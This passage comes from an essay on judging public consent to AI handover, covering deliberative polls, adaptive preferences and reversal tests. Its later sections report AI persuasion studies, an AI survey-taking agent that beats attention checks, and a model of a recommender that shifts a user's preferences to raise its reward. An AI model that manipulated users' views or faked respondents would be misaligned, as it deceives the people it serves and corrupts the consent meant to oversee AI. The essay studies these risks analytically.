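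2. They invite some of the sample to deliberate, usually for a weekend. Others may serve as a control group, answering the same questions at both times without taking part.
3. An advisory committee with members from rival camps agrees on briefing materials that set out the main options and the arguments for and against each.
4. Participants discuss the issue in small groups. Trained moderators keep anyone from dominating, and each group settles on questions for the experts.
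5. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in private. Researchers compare the two sets of answers and publish them. Nobody asks the groups to reach agreement.

The control group matters because news during the project could change everyone's answers. If support for a ban fell from 60% to 45% among participants and from 60% to 55% in the control group, deliberation would account for about ten points of the participants' fifteen-point drop.

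People's opinions can change a lot when they discuss an issue. At America in One Room, which Fishkin and his colleagues held in Texas in 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the country discussed five areas of policy. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Views on superintelligence may well be at least as open to change, since most people have argued about it less than about immigration, which had dominated American politics for years.

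AI companies have tried the method on smaller questions. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots with human-like manners as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Participants were not asked whether such machines should one day govern, so the results don't support any conclusions about human–AI arrangements. In a 2019 post, qfrerichs argues for deliberative polls on artificial general intelligence itself, partly because he thinks it unrealistic to expect every citizen to study every potential threat to humanity. He expects the results to help AI designers, the press and the public.

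### Who writes the briefing and who turns up

Whoever writes the briefing can strongly influence the result. Fishkin uses a committee of opponents, each of whom can object to a slanted passage. This works well when both sides accept the same basic statistics, but experts disagree about whether superintelligence could escape control and how likely it would be to kill everyone, and many of those who know most work for companies that want to build it. A committee could print the full range of estimates, but if they ran from almost zero to almost certain, readers would mainly learn that experts disagree. Organisers could test for bias by giving half the participants a briefing from advocates of a ban and the other half one from the companies, then letting each half question both camps. If the final answers were similar, the briefing probably did not decide the result. If they stayed far apart,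 it would be wrong to call either set the public's considered view. Briefings written by AI raise the further problem that AI systems may have shaped the answers.

Attendance is another source of bias, because few people will give up a weekend to take part. Suppose 40% of the public is worried about AI, and 10% of worried people accept the invitation but only 5% of the others do. Worried people would then make up 4 of every 7 participants, or 57%, before the discussion began. Organisers reduce the bias by paying participants and covering their travel and childcare. They can also use the first questionnaire to fill places so that 40% of participants are worried. Filling places this way corrects only for differences the researchers have measured, so it misses the people most likely to accept, who enjoy argument or are unusually willing to change their minds.

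Even with balanced materials and perfect attendance, most citizens will not have deliberated. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that asking them to follow the sample's conclusion is asking for blind deference. Participants may arrive with views typical of the public, but their views are no longer typical after two days of briefings. People who stayed at home have no more reason to obey 500 participants than to obey 500 professors. Defenders reply that voters already rely on parties, newspapers and friends, and that a random sample with no career at stake is a better guide than most of these. That is a good reason to listen to the sample, but it does not show that citizens should be bound by its conclusion.

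Two citizens' assemblies show how a public can take such advice without giving up the decision. In British Columbia's 2005 referendum, almost 58% voted for the electoral system its assembly had proposed, just short of the 60% the government required, so the old system stayed. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, which went well beyond what most politicians then supported. The following year, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. They had months to hear the arguments and could have rejected the change. An assembly on handover could advise the public in the same way, but its members' approval would not count as the approval of people who hadn't taken part.

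## Testing for adaptation and attachment to the status quo

Members of an assembly on handing control to AI could study the subject for months and still favour human control mainly because they have never lived under anything else. Others might favour AI rule because they had stopped believing that anyone could prevent it. Both groups could be well informed and keep their views for years, so tests of knowledge and consistency would not reveal the problem. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it by adjusting her wants to the options she has or expects to have. Status quo bias means favouring an option because it is the present state, when there is no other reason to favour it.

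### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster asks why we should judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants if those wants depend on what people think they can have. His example of such adaptation comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he expected not to get them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him. Yet a utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants would see no loss in doing so, because the fox no longer wants them.

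In a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fable illustrates adaptation slightly inaccurately, because the fox has a false belief about the grapes. A fox who lost his taste for them would have made no mistake. This matters for surveys because a good briefing can correct a false belief, such as that AI already runs most governments, but may have no effect on someone who has stopped caring who governs. Holton also gives two objections to treating an adapted want like any other. The first is that if people adapted to everything, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would give a government no guidance. The second is that the fox would still have been better off with the grapes.

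Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning, in which someone recognises that she can't have a thing and deliberately teaches herself to want what she can have. Stoics and Buddhists recommend this. A translator who loses her work to AI, for example, might decide to stop judging her life by her job. Adaptation also differs from learning, as when a fox tastes the grapes, finds them sour and so has a good reason to leave them alone. One way to tell learning from adaptation is to lower the branch, because a fox who had only adapted would probably want the grapes again.

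It is harder to separate adaptation from planning, as Colburn (2011) shows in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. Being unconscious is not enough to make adaptation a threat to autonomy, because hunger also arises unconsciously and nobody thinks it threatens our autonomy. A person's approval of her own wants is not enough to make them autonomous either. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife brought up to be obedient, who would rather not wash the dishes and wishes she did not feel that way. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Colburn proposes that adaptation works through covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what explains her preference. The fox in the fable, for example, could hardly go on despising the grapes if he knew he did so only because they were too high.

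### People who stop complaining

According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's idea covers only people who reject something they cannot have, to escape the discomfort of wanting it. The economist Amartya Sen worried more broadly that people who have been poor or oppressed for long enough may report being content. He often cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows called their health poor or indifferent. The widows were very unlikely to have been healthier, and Sen thought they had learned to expect little.

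Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think they were entitled to better. She concludes that governments should ask what people are actually able to do and be, using a list of central capabilities that includes health, bodily safety and political participation. Because political participation is on the list, Nussbaum could question the contentment of people under AI rule even if their material needs were met.

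Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences more carefully. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, developed in conditions that did not support flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. She does not think people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. Many are choosing the best of their bad options, like a woman who eats less than her sons because the family's future depends on their wages. Khader therefore wants development workers to question these preferences together with the people who hold them.

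Her definition is hard to apply to human–AI arrangements because people disagree about what flourishing requires. Someone who thinks self-government is part of a good life will regard contentment under AI rule as adaptation, while someone who thinks health and comfort are enough will not. A pollster who labels that contentment adaptive is therefore taking a side in the disagreement about flourishing.

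### Why adapted preferences may deserve respect

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who gives up hope of becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching has adapted to her limits, but it would be odd to tell her that she does not really want to teach. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner, 2011), he also denies that Colburn has shown that a hidden cause alone makes a preference defective. This seems right about many ordinary tastes, but it is less reassuring about political preferences, where the hidden cause may be someone else's power.

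Writers on disability object that talk of adaptation can be insulting. Many disabled people say their lives go well, and others often reply that they have merely got used to a misfortune. Elizabeth Barnes points out that this reply assumes disability is bad for people, which their testimony gives us reason to doubt. If observers treated contentment as evidence of adaptation whenever they disapproved of someone's circumstances, nothing that person said could change their minds.

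Surveys about AI carry a similar danger. Advocates of handover could say that everyone who wants human control is merely attached to the familiar, and their opponents could say that everyone who accepts AI rule has simply given up. Neither side could then learn anything from the other's answers. To treat both sides fairly, a pollster needs evidence of adaptation other than the answer itself, and must look for it among supporters of every arrangement.

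### Two directions of error

Nobody has ever lived in a rich society without work, so it is hard to judge how much people need work. Respondents who say that life without a job would be empty may be right, or they may be thinking of unemployment, which usually brings poverty and shame that a world run by superintelligence might not. Attitudes to death are similarly hard to judge. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but would not favour shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, complain that the council never explained why lives should be about as long as they are now. The wish to preserve human primacy may also reflect attachment to the status quo, since no living person has shared the planet with anything cleverer than people.

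Fear of losing control can distort answers the other way. If people believe that AI will govern no matter what they do, wanting it to govern spares them years of dread. Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees believe humans *will and should* hand over authority. Someone could reach those two conclusions independently, but accepting the first gives people a motive to accept the second. Elster also discusses counteradaptive preferences, in which people want something more because they can't have it. An announcement that human control was doomed might therefore make some people value it more.

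Habit and expectation can both shape the same person's preferences. A man may insist on human judges because he has never known any other kind, and accept AI generals because he thinks the arms race has made them inevitable.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord cite a study of Californian electricity customers as evidence that status quo bias is common. One group had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. Both were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep their service, such as having already bought a generator, but it is unlikely that so many people in both groups happened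 to have the service that suited them best.

To detect this bias in ethical judgements about consequences, Bostrom and Ord propose the following test.

1. Take a proposal to change something that varies by degree. Their main example is a safe treatment that would raise human intelligence.
2. If someone thinks the change would make things worse overall, ask her about a change in the opposite direction.
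3. If she thinks that would make things worse too, ask her why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If she has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the fact that most points on a curve are not peaks. If only a few of the possible levels of intelligence are better than the levels just above and below them, it would be a coincidence for humanity to be at one. Sometimes there is an explanation, and Bostrom and Ord consider four: evolution may have found the best level, switching may cost too much (as perhaps with American adoption of the metric system), the change may be too risky, or it may not benefit anyone who would exist without it. They argue that none of these succeeds against raising intelligence. A critic can also pass the test by favouring the opposite change. Michael Sandel, for example, opposes parents' use of genetic enhancement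 and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

The test works well on questions about delegating tasks. Suppose an AI system decides how urgently a hospital treats one in ten of its emergency patients. A respondent who opposes both raising the share to one in five and cutting it to one in twenty should be able to explain what is special about one in ten. She might answer that a tenth of cases are simple enough for the system.

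The reversal test doesn't work well on handover. Humans now hold all final authority, so respondents can't consider a larger human share. And if every transfer of final authority does harm, the best point on the scale is the end where we already are, so it would not be a coincidence that the status quo is best. We could use another scale, such as how easily citizens can remove their rulers. Someone who rejects handover because nobody could dismiss an AI ruler may also want human rulers to be easier to dismiss than they are today. If so, she passes the test, as Sandel does.

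Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their reversal test is less decisive about very large changes. The EA Forum's entry on the test extends it beyond applied ethics to any decision that would raise or lower something on a continuous scale, which still leaves out all-or-nothing choices. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

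People also have a legitimate reason to keep the status quo if handover is irreversible. Bostrom and Ord hold that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. Suppose handover is equally likely to make the world 10 units better or 10 units worse. The expected gains and losses are equal, so on their view uncertainty is no reason to refuse. But if 20 years of research would reveal which outcome to expect, people who waited could accept a good handover and decline a bad one. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 units on average, minus any losses from the delay. If those losses are less than 5 units, refusing handover today is sensible. This is a reason to answer "not yet" rather than "never", so a survey should offer both answers.

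### The double reversal test

In the second version of the test, poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a permanent gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should take the therapy. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than before. Nobody would put poison back in the water to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without the poison, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong initial case for taking it today. The advantage of this version is that anyone who answers has already weighed transition costs and risks.

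We can construct a similar test for handover.

1. An incurable illness damages everyone's judgement. Only an AI government could keep laws and courts as good as they are now. Should people accept one?
2. A century later the illness disappears and people recover. Should they take power back, if they can?

Someone who would accept AI rule and then keep it has a strong reason to favour it even without the illness, since healthy people would end up under AI rule either way. If she would instead take power back, her attachment to human rule isn't just a preference for the status quo, because by then AI rule is the status quo. The parallel with the poison is imperfect, because the gene therapy preserved the thing that was under threat, while this handover would preserve good government by giving up self-government. After a real handover, people might also find that they could not take power back,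 so a respondent who would want to do so has reason to insist at the first step on a temporary arrangement.

### Swapping which life is the present one

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, and that this shows we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. More than two dozen philosophers have treated the example as a decisive objection to theories that say only experiences matter. But readers of Nozick's story start outside the machine, so they might refuse because they want to keep the life they have.

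Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by giving 72 American undergraduates a story in which they had been in a machine all along and could leave. A third were told nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested both Nozick's story and new ones. In August 2012 he handed out questionnaires, each containing one of seven stories, in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. In the story he designed to be least biased, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now settle in one of them.

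| Experiment | Starting point | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's story | In reality | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard, no details of real life | In the machine | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard, real life in prison | In the machine | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard, real life as a rich artist | In the machine | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris | Half and half | 77 | about 45% |

If participants had cared only about contact with reality, it should not have mattered whether they started inside or outside the machine. But when De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already inside, half chose to stay even if real life offered them a fortune in Monaco. When he told other students that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. He still defends attachment to the status quo as the explanation, though in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) he also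 mentions risk aversion as a possible influence.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. With 24 people in a group, the margin of error on the 54% is about 20 points either way. The prison result is little evidence of attachment to the status quo, because people who value reality might still not want to live in prison. Weijers also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the gap between his 84% and De Brigard's 13%, since the samples and conditions differed.

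Basil Smith identified a more basic problem in 2011. De Brigard's students would have had to leave behind everyone they knew, and refusing to abandon friends is not a bias. Nozick's story, by contrast, does not make clear what happens to relationships. Smith's experiments suggest that this difference may have exaggerated the apparent status quo bias, though Weijers thinks some of it would remain.

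Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people stay out of the machine, but his later results suggest it is only part of the explanation. The share choosing reality fell by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the story of Boris. About 16 of those points came from removing distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work, and about 12 came from asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves. Only the last 12 or so came from dividing Boris's past equally between the two lives. In a 2011 survey that tested only this change, 75 of 124 students thought Boris should connect when his past was divided, compared with 45 of 93 when he had always lived in reality. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

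All these participants were students, apart from some of Smith's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses the objection that trained philosophers' judgements deserve more trust than those of untrained subjects. For surveys about AI, the experiments mainly show that people's answers can shift by many points depending on which life they think of as their own. We can't infer from them how large the effect would be for handover, which concerns who holds power over a whole society.

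### Cohen's defence of what exists

The socialist G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have reason to keep valuable things because they exist and are valuable. Suppose a museum could destroy an old painting and get a slightly better one in exchange. A curator who cared only about the total amount of beauty would agree. Cohen thought she would be treating the painting as a mere container of value, when part of responding properly to a valuable thing is wanting that particular thing to survive. He also thought people may cherish something because of its place in their own lives, as a family does with a battered table.

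If Cohen is right, some of what looks like status quo bias is reasonable attachment. A respondent could admit that AI rulers would pass slightly better laws and still want to keep a parliament that people built over centuries and learned to run themselves. Her view could change with the starting point without being irrational, because if she had grown up under a good AI government, she would have had a reason to preserve that one. An experiment that swaps the starting point therefore can't distinguish a biased respondent from one who agrees with Cohen.

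Cohen's argument applies only to valuable things, so it gives no reason to preserve cancer or child labour. It also allows a large enough gain to outweigh the loss of something good. A survey could therefore ask people what they value about human government, and how much better an alternative would have to be for them to give up human government. Their answers would help to show whether they have the kind of reason Cohen describes. An answer such as "it has always been this way" does not give a reason of that kind, because it does not identify anything valuable.

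### Questions that could reveal adaptation

A pollster could add several questions to an ordinary survey on human–AI arrangements.

- Ask how likely AI rule is, and separately which arrangement the respondent would choose if all were equally achievable. Adaptation would make support for handover higher among people who expect it, though people may also expect what they hope for.
- Show half the sample a real expert's argument that governments can still prevent handover, and the other half a real expert's argument that they can't. Then ask everyone which arrangement would be best if all were achievable. If 36% of the first half and 48% of the second favour handover, beliefs about what is possible have probably influenced what people want.
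- Describe the same two societies to everyone but vary which one already exists. Half would decide whether to leave human rule for AI rule, and half whether to leave two centuries of AI rule for human rule. The second group might reasonably infer that AI rule works, so both descriptions should say how well each government performs.
- Ask people who accept AI rule whether they would want control back if it cost nothing. This is the equivalent of lowering the branch.
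- Explain that people sometimes come to like what they think they cannot avoid, or to fear what they have never tried, and ask whether that might be true of them. If they keep their answer, it is more likely to be one they endorse on reflection, which is Bruckner's test.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. A person who has adapted can sincerely deny it, and someone who changes her answer after reading the explanation may just be trying to please the interviewer.

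An answer that shows signs of adaptation is weaker evidence about which arrangement is better. If a woman would approve of AI rule whether or not it was good for her, her approval is no evidence that it is good or bad for her, as with digital minds built to be content. The alternative she can't have may really be worse. Weijers reached a similar conclusion about the experience machine, where his least biased story gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

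Suppose that 580 of 1,000 respondents oppose handover and 420 favour it, and that these questions raise doubts about the answers of 190 opponents and 120 supporters. Without the influence of habit or resignation, opposition might have been anywhere from 39%, if all 190 of those opponents had changed sides, to 70%, if all 120 of those supporters had. The doubts therefore make the result less certain in both directions. The 310 people concerned still have a claim to an equal say, since nobody has to prove where their preferences came from before voting.

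## Checking whether AI systems shaped the opinions

Suppose a poll finds a majority for handover, and most of that majority formed their opinion while talking to an AI assistant whose maker would gain from handover. The maker cannot use the poll to justify handover, because that would justify an AI arrangement by approval that AI had produced. A preference is endogenous if the process or institution being judged helped produce it. If the assistant could have won support for any arrangement, good or bad, the approval is no more informative than approval from digital minds built to be content. Opposition can be endogenous too. If AI-written messages had turned people against superintelligence, a majority for a ban would be open to the same doubt.

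AI systems could affect a survey by persuading people, shaping what they write and find online, becoming the adviser they consult about everything, or filling in the questionnaire themselves. This problem is separate from adaptation to shrinking options, which can happen without anyone trying to influence anybody. Researchers have tested persuasion and fake respondents thoroughly, but know much less about the effects of years of daily advice.

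### What a conversation can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, that measured how far chatbots can move political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular stance, and then rated their agreement again. The models raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

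Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. After extra training for persuasion, a small, freely available model did at least as well as a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Restricting the biggest companies' models would therefore not stop a determined campaigner.

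Experiments before elections found similar results. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects are larger than video adverts usually have, although, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

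Human experts are less persuasive than AI systems, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and prepare in advance, and offered them cash bonuses for success. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them, so their advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make.

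Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* about a third remained after more than a month. The 2026 team questioned people again five to ten months later and found AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A poll in the week after a persuasion campaign could therefore give a very different result from a poll six months later. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

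Suppose 45% of the public favours shared rule, and half the public uses an assistant that raises support among its users by 10 percentage points. Support is then 55% among users and 45% among everyone else, so the national total is 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 45% = 50%. In general, the total changes by the share of people who use the assistant times its effect on them. If the effect faded to about a seventh, as in the 2026 follow-up, the total would fall to about 45.7%. If half of the users instead had an assistant that lowered support by 10 points, the total would stay at 45% even though both assistants had influenced their users.

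The 10 points here are a change in the percentage of people who support something. The experiments mostly measured changes in average agreement, and the same change in the average can turn more or fewer people into supporters, depending on how many were close to the middle.

### Suggested sentences and ranked links

An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 participants wrote at least five sentences about social media's effect on society, some with a writing assistant designed to suggest text favouring one side. A later pair of experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news'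 *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not notice the bias, and the suggestions influenced people more while they were writing than when they only read them.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. Someone explaining her view of human government might accept a true sentence about slow courts and never mention that she can vote her rulers out, so her answer would be one-sided even though she believed every sentence in it.

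The most direct test of views about AI itself used search results. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports a March 2016 experiment with 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about AI. Everyone could spend up to 15 minutes searching the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, another saw the most critical first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. In the two biased groups, 124 of 246 people (50%) preferred the side their rankings favoured before searching, and 155 (63%) did afterwards. Critical rankings moved people by 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, and favourable ones by only 0.4.

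Epstein and Li found that the order of search results can change what undecided people think of AI, but they excluded anyone with strong beliefs, and many people have heard far more about AI since 2016. They also asked whether AI was useful or dangerous, not whether it should govern. Lin and colleagues tested support for candidates and, in Massachusetts, a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, while both of Hackenburg's teams averaged their results across British policy issues. Their results show that conversation can change political opinions, but the effect on opinions about handover may be larger or smaller.

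### Years of advice

Few people will spend fifteen minutes listening to a chatbot argue about policy unless they are paid to. But many already ask an assistant about their health, work and relationships, and some talk to an AI companion every evening. A man who has confided in a companion for three years may oppose any law that would let a government switch it off, even if the companion has never mentioned politics. His attachment gives him a real interest in the decision, but a company's product created that attachment.

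The experimental evidence on this kind of reliance is indirect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed, and working with a biased system made them more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging constitutions, and people might trust an AI less on a subject they care about.

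A company could also alter millions of conversations at once. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical case in which a provider makes its assistant more soothing and hopeful when users discuss politics. The change might reduce anger about policing in the communities with the most reason to be angry, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out why. Similarly, a slightly more reassuring tone when discussing AI could lower support for a ban, even if the assistant said nothing false.

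*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that culture has broadly served human needs partly because it depended on humans to create it, pass it on and choose among its products. As AI systems take over more of the writing, recommending and conversation, whether an idea is good for people could matter less to whether it spreads. Changes in culture could then affect law and the economy. A public used to AI judges in films and AI friends at home might accept AI officials, whose decisions would increase society's dependence on AI and make the next transfer of power seem normal. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

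The argument describes a possible process without measuring it. Humans have produced plenty of culture that was bad for them, such as propaganda and cigarette advertising, so human authorship was never much of a guarantee that culture would be good for people. People might also rebel against AI-made culture once there is enough of it. But if the process did happen, it would produce a series of favourable polls much like the one in Caviola's scenario, so such polls would not be evidence that people had stayed in control.

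### When an AI can change the score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually train AI systems as if each person had one fixed reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues add a changeable "cognitive state", which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can alter this state, and the same action can get a different score after the state changes.

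In their simplest example, Bob can be in one of two states. In his natural state, he does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates each one the AI shows him −100. Seeing one puts him in the influenced state, where he rates each further one +100. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state, and we can score that as zero. The totals over four rounds depend on which state's ratings we use.

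| Whose scores count | The AI shows conspiracy theories every time | The AI leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −400 | 0 |
| Bob in his influenced state | +400 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = +200 | 0 |

The last row adds up *R*(θₜ, *a*ₜ) over the rounds, where θₜ is Bob's state and *a*ₜ is the AI's action in round *t*. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time maximise something close to this total. With more than two rounds, such a system gets the highest total by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

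Relying on Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that might solve the problem. Each either allows influence that people would probably object to or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many settings. We also can't determine from the numbers alone whether to trust Bob's earlier or later preferences. If the AI were introducing him to something he disliked at first and later had good reason to value, the same table would seem to show that the AI should persist.

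The equivalent for surveys is a public that opposes handover in one year's poll and approves of it in the next, after months with persuasive assistants. If a company trained a system to maximise approval in next year's poll, the system could do so by changing respondents' opinions without changing the arrangement. A government should therefore want to see both polls and an account of what happened between them.

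### Answers that no person gave

All of this assumes that a person answered the questionnaire. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI agent that takes online surveys by itself. The agent adopts an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. An operator can also instruct it to favour one side of a poll.

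In the earlier example, where 42% of 1,000 people want handover and 58% oppose it, adding 160 fake supporters would produce a tie. They would make up about 14% of the enlarged sample.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such agents are in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, then kept the five tests that caught AI agents and rarely flagged humans. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of these five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Verasight, whose polls on pauses and AI rights were discussed earlier, had a rate of 8.6%. Some of these failures may have come from people looking up or pasting answers.

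In the same study, respondents who failed the tests gave the ethics of using AI to complete surveys an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 from those who passed. The average rating on Mechanical Turk was well above that of people interviewed in person until the researchers removed the suspicious responses. Fake respondents could therefore bias a survey about AI in favour of AI, as well as adding noise.

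Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and mix up separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from another. Prolific paid for that study and employs one of Rothschild's co-authors, so an independent check would be welcome. Still, Zhang's team also got its best result on Prolific. The team's tests caught every agent that had no human help and whose designers did not know what the tests were.

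One agent was never caught, but its designer knew the tests. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so nobody would use it to make money, but someone who wanted to change a poll on handover might accept the loss. Running 160 such agents, one survey each, would cost about $1,000, although a platform that checks identities could stop most of them from signing up.

Real people who use AI are harder to classify. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. A respondent might ask a chatbot to tidy her grammar, or she might paste in a chatbot's answer because she has no opinion of her own. In the second case, the pollster records the chatbot's answer about superintelligence as the opinion of a verified adult.

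### The objection that politics makes all preferences

The political theorist Lisa Disch doubts that there is any public opinion free of influence to protect. In *Making Constituencies* (2021), she rejects the idea that voters already know what they want and representatives merely pass it on. People often form political preferences in response to what parties, movements and leaders offer them, and may come to see themselves as a group only when someone addresses them as one. Suffragists, for example, changed what many women and men thought women were entitled to. Disqualifying opinions because they were influenced would rule out nearly all political opinions, including opposition to AI that people learned from films and campaigners.

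Disch is right that influence alone cannot disqualify an opinion. In earlier work she proposed judging representation by how much it prompts the people represented to object. The suffragists could pass this test because they argued in public against well-funded opponents, and voters could later change their minds about the parties that had supported the suffragists. A company that persuades people to support handover in private conversations has no opponent there to answer it, and handover would end voters' power to reconsider. So we need a way to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence, and there are several candidates.

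Disclosure is the most obvious safeguard, but it does not reliably protect people from influence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, warning people before or after the task made no difference. In earlier search-engine research that Epstein and Li cite, the few people who noticed the bias shifted further than the rest. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that warning people about a chatbot's partisan bias made it less persuasive. That chatbot was meant to correct misconceptions about economics, so the warning may also have kept some people from learning something true. Users are entitled to know when a model has instructions to promote an arrangement, but disclosure does not make their later approval independent.

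Accuracy also matters, and attempts to persuade can reduce it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% under other instructions. Participants in the 2026 experiments could barely tell which persuaders made things up. But accuracy is not enough, because an assistant could truthfully describe the diseases that a superintelligence might cure and never mention that people might lose the vote.

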